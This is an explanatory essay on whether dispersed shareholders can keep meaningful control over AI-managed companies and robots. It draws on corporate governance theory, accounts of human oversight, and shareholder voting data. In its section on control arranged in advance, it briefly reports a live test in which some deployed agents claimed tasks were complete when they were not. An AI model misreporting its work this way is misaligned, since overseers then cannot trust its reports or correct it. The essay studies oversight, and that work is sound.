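# Human control over AI-managed companies and robots with many owners

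## Automated companies, robots and their owners

An automated company is a company in which AI agents and robots do most of the management and most of the work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. An AI manager is an agent that makes a company's day-to-day decisions about matters such as prices, purchases, hiring and schedules. One founder may own the whole company, or ownership may be dispersed, with thousands of shareholders, households, firms or public bodies each owning a part too small to let them decide alone. Dispersed ownership raises the question of whether people can keep control of a company when machines run it and no single person owns it.

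Software already makes some management decisions on a large scale. The American delivery platform DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million couriers who are not employees, according to *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, an article from the Swiss business school IMD. On such platforms, algorithms hire, rate and dismiss couriers and set their pay. AI agents in late 2026 can also do much of the office work around these decisions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for one of the year's leading models, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, doing research and installing software among the model's uses. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Developers have already put agents in charge of real small businesses.

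Descriptions of a large company with no human managers are still guesswork. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives his own essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 25% chance of being roughly right. In it, copies of one AI chief executive replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, plan every product, answer every customer and handle every negotiation. *A brief history of the automated corporation*, a scenario written as a history from 2041, includes more humans. Many of its companies have a human board of directors and a few human workers, with effectively no humans in the management layers between them.

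As an invented example, a company of that second kind runs a parcel warehouse with 400 robots, which fetch, sort and load. An AI manager makes 50,000 decisions a day, including which robot goes where, which parcels leave first, what to charge a new customer and when to order spare parts. The company employs two human supervisors. Its 100,000 small shareholders elect a human board, and if their stakes are equal, each owns 0.001% of the company.

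In a warehouse run by an AI manager, the shareholders can replace the board, the board can dismiss the AI manager, and the supervisors can halt the robots. But on an ordinary day the AI manager makes nearly all the decisions, using a model that another company built and may update overnight.

### What the shareholders have bought

A shopkeeper who owns her shop outright has a right to its income and a right to decide how to run it. Because she works there all day, she can also see that her decisions are carried out. In a large company, a person can have some of these without the others. Formal control is the legal right to decide, overrule, dismiss or switch off. Effective control is the practical ability to make a system do what one wants and to stop it when it does not. A shareholder in the warehouse has a tiny share of the profit and of the formal control but, acting alone, no effective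 control.

Arguments about robots often conflate income and control. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, published by IZA World of Labor, the labour economist Richard Freeman asks readers to imagine a machine that can do their job and earn their present pay. A worker who owned the machine would keep the pay and gain free time, but if someone else owned it, the worker would have to look for a new job at lower pay. Freeman therefore wants workers to own part of the capital that replaces them, through employee share schemes, profit-sharing, mutual funds or pension funds, and he warns of a new economic feudalism if they do not. This is a persuasive argument about income, but it does not settle who gives the robots their orders. If a pension fund holds shares in a warehouse company, for example, its members benefit from the profit, but the fund's managers normally vote the shares.

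The economist Gardiner Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, illustrated the difference between owning a business and controlling it with the example of a child who owns a business while a guardian has the power over it. Means then examined who had the actual power to choose the board of directors at each of the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. He concluded that management had this power in 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth. Groups owning half or more of the shares controlled only 11% of the companies, with 6% of the wealth. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder had 0.34% of the stock, the twenty largest together had 2.7%, and no director held as much as 0.1%.

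Managers who owned almost no shares kept control through shareholder elections. A small shareholder could ignore the annual meeting, attend and cast a vote too small to matter, or sign a proxy, a form that handed the vote to a committee chosen by the existing management. Managers could thus "virtually dictate their own successors", as Means put it, without breaking any rule or buying any stock. Shareholders sometimes revolted. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, removed its chairman by winning 59% of all outstanding votes, but he needed an expensive campaign and one of the most famous names in American business.

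Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle made the separation of ownership from control famous a year later in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which describes how companies combined the property of hundreds of thousands of people under unified management. Their evidence was thinner than the book's reputation suggests. Cheffins (2018) points out in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation* that the book classed 88 of the 200 companies as management-controlled but had direct evidence for only 21. A government inquiry with legal powers to gather data found that 61 of the 200 largest companies had no centre of ownership control in 1939. The pattern became the norm only after the Second World War. Since then pension funds, asset managers and other institutions have come to hold most shares in American public companies, and some legal scholars conclude that the premise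 of dispersed ownership no longer holds. Cheffins disagrees, because the institutions could in theory act together against executives but mostly leave them alone. On his account, the warehouse's managers would be in much the same position if the 100,000 savers held their shares through a few large funds.

### Why managers and owners diverge

Separating ownership from control does harm mainly when managers don't do what owners want. Adam Smith doubted in 1776 that they always would, and described company directors as managers "of other people's money". *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with that passage and states the problem in its modern form. A principal engages an agent to do something that involves making decisions on the principal's behalf. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. A manager who owns 5% of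 a company bears only five cents of every dollar it wastes on his office, so he will spend more on the office than a sole owner would.

Jensen and Meckling divide the resulting "agency costs" into the money the principal spends on monitoring, the money the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding), and the loss that remains after both. At the warehouse, monitoring costs include the supervisors' wages and the fee for any outside audit. The AI manager has no money to back a guarantee, so its supplier would have to provide one. Dispersed ownership makes monitoring harder to pay for. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and would save the company $1 million. Each shareholder would gain only about $10 from the saving, so none of them will commission the audit alone, though it would benefit them all.

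This theory only partly fits a software manager, according to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Its vocabulary of delegation, reporting and constraint still applies, but its assumption of a self-interested agent whom the principal can bring into line with incentives does not. They replace that assumption with misalignment and drift, meaning that the system may have picked up dispositions in training, or may develop them later, that depart from what the owner specified. The difference matters for remedies. According to *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Berle and Means feared self-dealing by managers and looked mainly to the law, while Jensen and Meckling worried about perks and stressed private remedies such as incentive pay. It is not obvious how a share bonus would influence an AI manager. In *What fully automated firms will look like*,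 Patel expects the agency problem to vanish inside the automated firm, where every worker is a copy with the same aims, but to get worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI chief executive would know everything that happens in the company while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

### Who decides what the contract left out

Owners cannot write down in advance what they want in every situation. Grossman and Hart (1986) built a theory of the firm on this fact in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. A contract grants specific rights, and the owner of the asset holds all the rights it does not mention. They call these residual rights of control, and define ownership as the purchase of them. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then wants more because the book sells well. If the contract does not cover a second print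 run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to do it, and can refuse or charge a high price.

Grossman and Hart therefore "do not distinguish between ownership and control". This seems to contradict Means, but the two accounts are mostly about different things. Grossman and Hart ask who has the right to fill the gaps, and in a company the answer is the shareholders as a group, who delegate the right to the board. Means asked who fills them in practice. At the warehouse, nobody wrote a rule for a day when a snowstorm shuts two motorways and a hospital's parcels compete for loading space with those of the largest customer. The shareholders have the right to settle that, but the AI manager does it in about a second and they never hear of it. A great many of the 50,000 daily decisions are small gaps of this kind.

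Parties outside the company can also hold residual rights. A machine's owner has only the rights over it that nobody else has kept or taken. If the warehouse bought its robots but licenses the software that controls them, the contract may leave the manufacturer the right to change that software.

### People in, on and out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop", a common term for a person's role in an automated system, to aviation, where the person prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises serious actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three categories. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a person's command. A weapon with a human on the loop fires by itself while an operator watches and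 can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects targets and fires without any human input.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it continues, but the person could have changed the result, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. For example, if the AI manager may not spend more than $10,000 until a supervisor clicks "approve", the supervisor is in the loop, however routine the clicking becomes. If the message instead reads "this order will go through in 30 seconds unless you object", the screen looks almost the same, but the supervisor is now on the loop, and an order placed during her lunch break goes through.

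Two supervisors cannot properly review all 50,000 decisions before they take effect. Working eight hours each, they have 57,600 seconds between them, or a little over one second per decision. If the AI manager referred only one decision in a hundred, they would have just under two minutes for each and no time for anything else. Baum and colleagues argue more generally that reviewing every action of an agent defeats the purpose of delegating to it. They would shift much of the control to rules that people set beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask, and to inspection afterwards. Baum and Laux count both as ways of being on the loop, although a weekly review can correct only later decisions.

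A person on the loop can also have very little control. Human Rights Watch classed weapons as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to be meaningful, and it quoted an expert on a rocket-defence system whose operator had half a second to use a veto. The warehouse supervisors have longer than that to stop a robot they can see, but they may have no chance of noticing a pricing rule that slowly goes wrong. For human control to be meaningful, people must understand the system and be able to intervene well enough that its conduct responds to their reasons.

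### Two rival claims about the warehouse

One claim is that dispersed ownership keeps control dispersed. No single shareholder can turn the 400 robots to a private purpose, and anyone who wants to misuse the company must first win over many others. The residual rights, including the right to dismiss the AI manager, stay with a large and varied group. In an economy of many such companies, different owners would give their AI managers different instructions, so one owner's bad judgement would do limited damage. Supporters can admit that small shareholders are usually passive, but point out that Rockefeller's fellow shareholders were passive too until somebody gave them a reason to vote. They can add that AI may make it easier to monitor the company, because an agent could read the accounts for a shareholder who would never open them for the sake of $10.

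The opposing claim is that control can centralise anyway, through concentrated ownership or shared AI advice. Concentrated ownership lets one party or a small group decide alone, and gaining that control need not take much money. Means described how the Van Sweringen brothers used a chain of holding companies to control eight railroads with over two billion dollars of assets on an investment of less than twenty million. AI might also lead to larger companies. Patel expects automated firms to grow much larger than today's, though he doubts that one would take over the whole economy, because a firm without market competition would lose its measure of success. In *A brief history of the automated corporation*, the companies with the most data on good management are best placed to start new ones, and conglomerates spread until regulators break up monopolies. Shared advice would centralise control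 without any change in ownership. In the same scenario, directors whom the law requires to be human rely on AI for much or all of their work, and in some countries most companies end up running on the same management software. The warehouse's shareholders could become similarly dependent on AI if most of them asked one of a few models how to vote. A flaw in a popular model, or a change made by its developer, would then sway thousands of votes at this company and many others, even though share ownership remained as dispersed as before.

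## What counts as meaningful human control

Whether dispersed ownership keeps people in control of the warehouse depends on what control requires when a machine makes the decisions. The most developed answer comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argued that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. This principle of "meaningful human control" won wide support among scholars and policy-makers. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wrote in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that nobody had worked out in detail what it meant, and they set out to do so.

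They did not think being in the loop was enough for meaningful control. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to influence what happens. Someone may also control one part of a process but not the parts that matter more.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help someone but be unable to do so, so his behaviour does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed man's behaviour does respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through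 which people act, and they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition says that the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Writers on the subject also use "moral reasons" for goals, plans, norms and values. The test is what the system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. A system can get good results and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. A husky in the snow would have fooled it. The warehouse's AI manager might always load a hospital's parcels first, as the board wants for the sake of the patients, but do so only because the hospital pays the highest rate. Nobody would notice until the hospital negotiated a discount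 and the manager started loading its parcels last.

The relevant reasons can come from designers or legislators, not only from the person operating the system. So a self-driving car should obey traffic laws even if its passenger is in a hurry.

Under the tracing condition, the system's conduct must be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for the system's conduct. The link can run through an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

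Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent in some respect. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The same could happen at the warehouse if the software supplier's engineers know that the AI manager handles unusual orders badly, but a conscientious board has never heard of the problem.

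### Whose reasons, and what if they conflict?

The tracking condition does not specify what kind of reason a system should respond to. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes the reasons that move a person from the reasons that count in favour of an action. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has only the first kind. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track the second kind, because a theory of control built on responsibility needs good reasons and not just motives. But on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone. If so, we cannot identify who controls a system from the fact that it tracks good reasons. Veluwenkamp prefers to solve this by using tracing alone to determine who is responsible. This is uncomfortable for owners, because an AI manager could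 respond to excellent reasons without responding to its owners in particular.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises a different problem, that reasons often fail to single out one best action. In an example Kozlovski borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal, and more information might not settle the choice. Businesses face such choices too. Suppose the warehouse company must either close one of two depots or cut everyone's hours at both. An AI manager can list the reasons for each option, but to decide, it needs a way to weigh them, and there may be no correct way to program in. One proposal is to rank reasons by how closely they bear on the action. Kozlovski replies that this requires a common unit of measurement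 that may not exist.

Open choices also make tracing harder. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that picks a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess", which explains what is good about the banana but not why the planner chose it over the pear. If a system recommends one patient over another for an organ transplant, the doctor who has to justify the choice needs to know what trade-offs the system's designers built in. A system could make no recommendation when a choice is open, but it would not be much use if open choices are common.

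The 2018 account seems compatible with this objection, because it already allowed that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. But the objection shows that a human decision matters most when reasons don't settle a choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work Kozlovski draws on, argues that in such cases a person can commit herself to one option and so create a new reason for it. If the AI manager settles the depot question by a hidden weighting, no person has made that commitment.

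### Control arranged in advance

A person cannot make a new commitment 50,000 times a day, so Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write her rules in advance in a "normative agenda". The agenda includes the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, when it must stop and ask, and what it should weigh when the rules give no answer. She revises the agenda after each inspection of the agent's work.

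They use the example of an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence to show why single decisions are the wrong thing to check. Each time the agent declines a meeting, the refusal is sensible, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising students but never wrote that down, and she discovers the omission only by looking at the whole pattern. A review of single deliveries at the warehouse could likewise miss that one poor district always gets its parcels last.

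The method requires an agent that can take in reasons as well as fixed rules, records that are readable by humans and not only by machines, and revisions that take effect quickly. The records must also be true. Baum and colleagues cite a live test in which some deployed agents reported a task as complete when it was not. They conclude that nobody should yet deploy a high-risk system that cannot meet these requirements. They also concede that agendas and inspection logs could become a ritual that gives only the appearance of control.

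*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* contains similar but more practical advice. It recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, with looser approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Both proposals assume that somebody can set the rules. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person in charge, and say it would need further work to cover an institution or several people who share oversight. A company with 100,000 shareholders and a board would need that further work because it is an institution and many people share its oversight.

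### Four working conditions

Tracking and tracing describe a whole arrangement of people and machines. To apply them to a particular supervisor, director or owner, it helps to ask what that person must be able to do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four requirements for someone who oversees an AI system: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. With some changes, these yield four working conditions for meaningful control:

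1. The person knows what the system is doing.
2. She understands it well enough to see why it acts as it does and what would happen if she intervened.
3. She can change or stop it in time to make a difference.
4. She can bear the cost of doing so.

The first two conditions split one requirement from Sterz and colleagues into two, because a supervisor can watch every robot on a screen without knowing why they are all heading for the same door. Self-control matters mainly because it affects the first and third conditions. If a job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the supervisor will miss what the system does. The conditions leave out good intentions because the question here is whether someone has control, not whether she uses it well.

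The fourth condition needs more defence. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for fun. They count only pseudo-options as a lack of power. But an option that would ruin the person is different from one that is merely unattractive. Fischer and Ravizza list coercive threats among the things that can excuse a person from responsibility, and an owner who would lose her company by switching off the AI manager is in a similar position, even if nobody has threatened her. Since every intervention causes some loss, the condition needs a threshold. A reasonable one is that the person could bear the loss and stay in business.

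All four conditions come in degrees. A shop's stock-ordering agent calls for less understanding than a robot that lifts heavy loads near people.

### One person, a group or nobody

An individual has control if she meets all four conditions herself. In a large company hardly anyone will, but a group may meet them together. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that effective oversight often has to be spread over several people and organisations. In one of their examples, three people oversee an AI that writes radiology reports, and none of them could do the whole job alone. A radiologist corrects errors in a particular patient's report, a system designer watches for a decline in performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model.

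Several people with partial views need a procedure to exercise control as a group. Information has to reach someone who understands it, the group needs a rule for making decisions, and someone must be responsible for carrying them out in time. Gaube and colleagues insist on assigning these tasks explicitly. A board that meets every quarter can control the warehouse's pricing policy this way, but it can't control a price error that will bankrupt the company within days unless it has authorised someone to act between meetings.

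The philosophical accounts are hard to apply to groups. Tracing requires at least one person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, but a well-organised group might divide these among its members. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk but, for simplicity, leave out responsibility held by the group itself. The law has a related difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act relies on providers disclosing information to others in the chain, which does not solve the problem of "many hands" when different companies build the model, turn it into an agent and deploy it. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but not every agent is high-risk, and the high-risk obligations will now take effect only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type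 of system.

A person has mere influence over an outcome if she can make it somewhat more or less likely but cannot decide it, either alone or through a procedure that binds the system. A customer who complains about late parcels has influence over the warehouse. So does a courier who posts an angry video, and he may well have more influence than most shareholders do.

### Five test cases

The cases below are invented, and differ in which of the four conditions fails.

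| Case | Knows what it is doing | Understands it | Can stop it in time | Can bear the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor who approves everything | Partly | No | Yes | Usually | Formal control only |
| Owner who would go bankrupt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Formal control only |
| Holder of an index fund | No | No | No | Has no switch to use | Influence at most |
| Board that always follows good advice | Yes | Depends on the board | Yes | Yes | Group control if it understands |
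| Market of firms with attentive owners | Own firm only | Own firm only | Own firm only | Own firm only | Control of each firm, none of the market |

Suppose a supervisor must approve 300 purchase orders a day and has approved all of the last 6,000. Her record does not prove that she lacks control, because a careful supervisor would also approve 6,000 good orders. Her control depends on whether she would refuse a bad one, which the company could test by adding a few false orders to the queue. If she would approve those too, the purchases do not track her reasons, even though none goes through until she clicks. She may still get the blame. Kozlovski describes Herbert, a manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of accredited hiring software, not knowing that it is biased against Black women. Herbert made the decision, but he cannot say why the software advised it, and is in effect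 a messenger. People in such a position seem to notice their lack of control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

The second case is a woman who owns a small warehouse outright. She has studied her AI manager closely, dislikes the way it treats drivers and can switch it off from her phone. But a replacement would take three weeks to install, and she has only enough cash for ten days without income. She meets the first three conditions and has the full legal right to decide, yet the system will keep treating drivers in a way she dislikes. A larger cash reserve, a second supplier or a few employees who could run the warehouse by hand would give her control back, so her control depends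 partly on money. If she dismissed her last human dispatcher to save money, knowing that this would leave her dependent on the software, we can trace responsibility for her position back to that decision, as with the drunk driver. But being responsible for her position doesn't mean she is in control now.

The holder of an index fund is worse placed in most respects. The fund owns a small part of every company in an index, and its manager normally votes the shares. The holder may not know that the warehouse company exists. She can sell at little cost, but she would have to sell her stake in every other company in the fund too, and the robots would carry on as before. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a tracker fund as an everyday example of tracking because it follows the market, but it does not follow its investors' opinions. Whether index fund holders have control as a group depends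 on how well shareholder voting works.

The board is the hardest case. Two boards might each accept every recommendation from an AI adviser for three years, with excellent results. The first board's directors read the analysis, test its assumptions and would have rejected a poor proposal, while the second's could not tell a poor proposal from a good one. Only the first board has control, though the minutes of both may look identical. The second has kept formal authority, but the adviser has the real authority. Even the first board's control is weaker when reasons leave a choice open, as with the two depots, because good advice can then settle a question that the directors could reasonably have decided the other way. Kozlovski warns that decision-makers who see several reasonable options may be less inclined to contest the system's choice. An adviser that presented both options and their trade-offs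 would leave the board to commit to one.

In the last case, ten warehouse companies each have an owner who meets all four conditions. Every AI manager finds that the same factory sells the cheapest replacement motors, and every owner checks the figures and agrees. A flood then closes the factory, and within weeks all ten companies are short of working robots. None of the owners chose this outcome, all of them would have rejected it, and none could have prevented it by changing her own supplier. The market as a whole tracked nobody's reasons. Kozlovski points out that the account of tracking and tracing applies to a technology's social, legal and political surroundings as well as to the device, so it is relevant here even though a market is not a machine. Nobody has ever controlled a market, and many people think that is an advantage. But a public authority that could see the ten companies'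 orders and require a second supplier would give people some control as a group, which attentive owners cannot achieve by each looking after her own firm.

### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose an owner tells her AI manager to cut a few minutes from every driver's paid hours, and it does. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), the system can be under meaningful human control, just as a weapon is when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. Sterz and colleagues would call her oversight ineffective because her intentions do not fit the role. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the system would fail the tracking condition because there is no good reason to cheat the drivers. The four working conditions agree with the 2018 account. The owner is acting wrongly, but she does not lack control, and a definition that said she did would make it harder to see who holds power.

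The accounts also differ on whether responsibility requires control over the particular harm. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is responsible for a risk only if she has the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with it. Baum and colleagues argue for "strict moral answerability", under which the person in charge owes an explanation for harm within the scope of her role even if she could not have foreseen it and did everything right, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, since Baum and colleagues accept that someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame. But if Baum and colleagues are right, a company can always have a person who answers for its AI manager, even if nobody could have stopped it.

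## The argument that many owners keep control spread out

If a company can end up with an AI manager that nobody can stop, one precaution is to limit how much any one manager or owner runs. People made similar arguments for dispersed ownership long before AI managers existed. Some cared mainly about income, others about political power or about who knows enough to make a decision.

### The advocates

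In *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, Freeman (2018) proposes three "laws of robo-economics". The first is that robots become better substitutes for human workers over time. The second is that technology makes robots cheaper, which pushes down pay wherever people compete with them. The third is that the distribution of income depends on who owns the robots. Freeman doesn't expect work to disappear, because even if robots were better at every task, firms would still hire people for whatever people could do more cheaply. But if a robot can pack parcels for $4 an hour, a human packer who wants to keep the job may have to accept about the same.

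In his article for IZA World of Labor, Freeman also considers trade unions and redistribution through taxes. He thinks unions have become too weak and government budgets too tight for either remedy to be enough, so workers need to own capital. He wants governments and firms to start soon, while they still need human workers to put the new machines into use. The record so far is discouraging. Freeman notes that the share of company stock held by pension funds stopped growing before reaching the level the management writer Peter Drucker had expected, and that employee share plans levelled off at about 10% of private-sector jobs.

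The economist James Meade raised a similar worry in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He imagined automated industries that needed few workers and belonged to a few very rich people, while many others competed for jobs as their servants. One alternative he explored was a "property-owning democracy", in which nearly every household has substantial capital. Meade valued property partly for the independence it brings, since a person with savings can turn down a bad offer and live on them for a while. The warehouse owner who couldn't afford to switch off her AI manager lacked that independence.

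The philosopher John Rawls took up Meade's term "property-owning democracy" and gave it a more political meaning. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he contrasted it with a welfare state that tops up low incomes but lets a small class own nearly all productive property. Rawls objected that such a class would control the economy and, indirectly, politics. His objection would also apply if a small class owned the robots and everyone else received a generous income from them. He wanted institutions to spread capital and education widely from the start, so that less would need correcting later.

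In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, and that no central planner could collect it all. When tin becomes scarce, its users see the price rise and economise without needing to know why. A warehouse owner who knows that a nearby bridge floods every March can plan around it, even if no central planner knows about the flooding. This is a good reason to have many decision makers, but a weaker reason to have many shareholders, because the AI manager of an automated warehouse probably knows more about the bridge than its shareholders do.

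Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, is more worried about conquest. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central protector, such as better cybersecurity and protection against airborne disease. He gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with a very decentralised government. By the same reasoning, a town whose households own secure robots would be harder to coerce than one that rents them all from a single company. But Buterin doubted that a balance among many rival AIs would last. He had seen how hard it was for Ethereum's developers to keep any one piece of software from running more than half of the network.

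Writers on internet forums about AI risk sometimes point out that many people in rich countries already own shares, if only through their pensions. If robots make production far cheaper, even a small holding might pay for a comfortable life, and it may come with votes. Governments could tax the owners and use the money to buy shares for everyone else. On this view, people would keep an income and some influence after their work had lost its market value.

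### Four premises and a conclusion

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but together they suggest one:

1. Owners can supervise and overrule the machines that manage their property.
2. They can afford to go on doing so.
3. Ownership stays dispersed.
4. Owners decide independently of one another.

Therefore, control over the machines stays with many people.

Freeman, Meade and Rawls all want the third premise to be true, and Meade's point about savings supports the second. Hayek explains why the fourth is valuable. The first premise gets the least defence, perhaps because the owner of a shop or a loom could usually tell whether it was doing what she wanted. The following sections test these premises, but the conclusion might not follow even if all four were true.

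One difficulty is that "owners" can mean each owner or all of them together. If 10,000 households each own a robot and can overrule it, then 10,000 people have control of something. If 100,000 people own one warehouse company, they can overrule its AI manager only as a group, and only if they have a working procedure for reaching a decision. Hayek and Buterin mostly have in mind separate control like the households', whereas pension funds and small shareholdings create shared ownership like the warehouse company's.

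The fourth premise also applies differently to households and shareholders. Independence protects households because one family's mistake doesn't affect the others. But shareholders will never dismiss a board unless they coordinate. Rockefeller won at Standard Oil of Indiana because he persuaded thousands of people to vote the same way. Joint owners need to form their opinions separately and then act together, which is harder than doing either alone.

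### No ruler, but perhaps nobody steering

The ten warehouse owners who all bought motors from one factory controlled their own companies but not the market, and the 10,000 households could likewise control their own robots but not the combined effect. Suppose each household has a robot that pushes snow from the drive into the road. Every owner understands her robot, can stop it from her phone without losing much, and makes up her own mind. After a heavy snowfall, the roads are impassable and an ambulance can't get through. A household that stops its robot removes only one ten-thousandth of the problem and can't get its car out. All four premises hold and nobody rules the town, yet the roads are in a state that no one chose.

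An advocate of dispersed ownership can reply that its purpose is to let people limit what others do to them, not to let them choose where the economy goes. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that we should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule. Dispersed ownership does well by that test. If one warehouse's AI manager treats its drivers badly, a rival can hire them. Customers can take their parcels elsewhere, and shareholders can sell. Company law also commonly requires a shareholder vote on a merger or a change to the charter, which gives shareholders a veto. Hayek would add that a market often does better when no one steers it.

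This is a good reply, and it may be enough for the worst outcome, in which one person commands most of the machines. The powers to refuse, leave or block a decision are worth keeping, but each has gaps. A shareholder who sells passes her vote to a buyer who may care less, and the sale affects the company only if enough people sell to push the price down. Leaving helps a customer only if she can find a rival that behaves differently. A veto can prevent a merger, but it can't make a company install a safer braking system. None of these powers helps the patient in the ambulance, who isn't a customer of any of the households.

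The town can solve its problem with a rule about where robots put snow, but people have to decide on that rule together. Rawls never proposed replacing democratic government with dispersed property. So the four premises support the modest conclusion that no single party controls the machines. The stronger claim that people control them as a group also requires a working procedure for joint decisions. In a company with many owners, the main procedure is the shareholder vote.

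### How a share becomes a say

Suppose the warehouse's 100,000 equal shareholders vote on whether to commission the $50,000 audit that would save the company $1 million. If 28,000 of them vote, one more shareholder's vote changes the result only if those 28,000 votes are tied. When every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of a tie among n voters is about √(2/(πn)), or one in 210 here. But if each voter has a 52% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie falls to about one in a trillion.

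Nobody knows the level of support as exactly as either assumption requires. Suppose instead that any result between 40% and 60% is equally likely. That range contains about 5,600 possible vote counts and only one is a tie, so the chance of deciding the vote is about one in 5,600. The shareholder would gain roughly $10 from the audit, which makes her vote worth less than a fifth of a cent to her. She would be wasting her time if she cared only about her own money. But for all the shareholders together, the same chance of a $950,000 net gain is worth about $170. A small holder who cares about the others therefore has a decent reason to vote if the contest is close and she can tell which side is right.

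Most individual shareholders don't vote. In the 2025 season, individuals voted 28% of their shares, the lowest level in nine years, while institutions voted 76.6% of theirs, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments*. Another review on the same forum, *say on pay 2025 proxy voting review of large asset managers* (2026), cites a study with a similar result for individuals but higher turnout among institutions, in which about 71% of retail shareholders and 9% of institutional shareholders didn't vote. Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* gives an average quorum of 84% for 2026, but a quorum counts all shares represented at a meeting, which can include shares that brokers vote on routine items without hearing from the owners.

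Low turnout gives more weight to those who vote. At 2025 turnout rates, if individuals owned 30% of a company's shares and institutions owned 70%, holders would vote about 62% of all the shares, and individuals would cast less than 14% of those votes. Three fund managers who together owned 15.5% of the company and always voted would cast a quarter of the votes.

The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, often called the Big Three, run many of the index funds that buy shares in every large company. They vote the shares bought with millions of people's savings in a few very large blocks. The say-on-pay review puts their combined holdings at 15–16% of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, while Semafor's *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* puts them at around 20% of the average company in it. The review also cites research in which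 the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found that BlackRock and Vanguard alone cast more than 20% of the votes in 2021.

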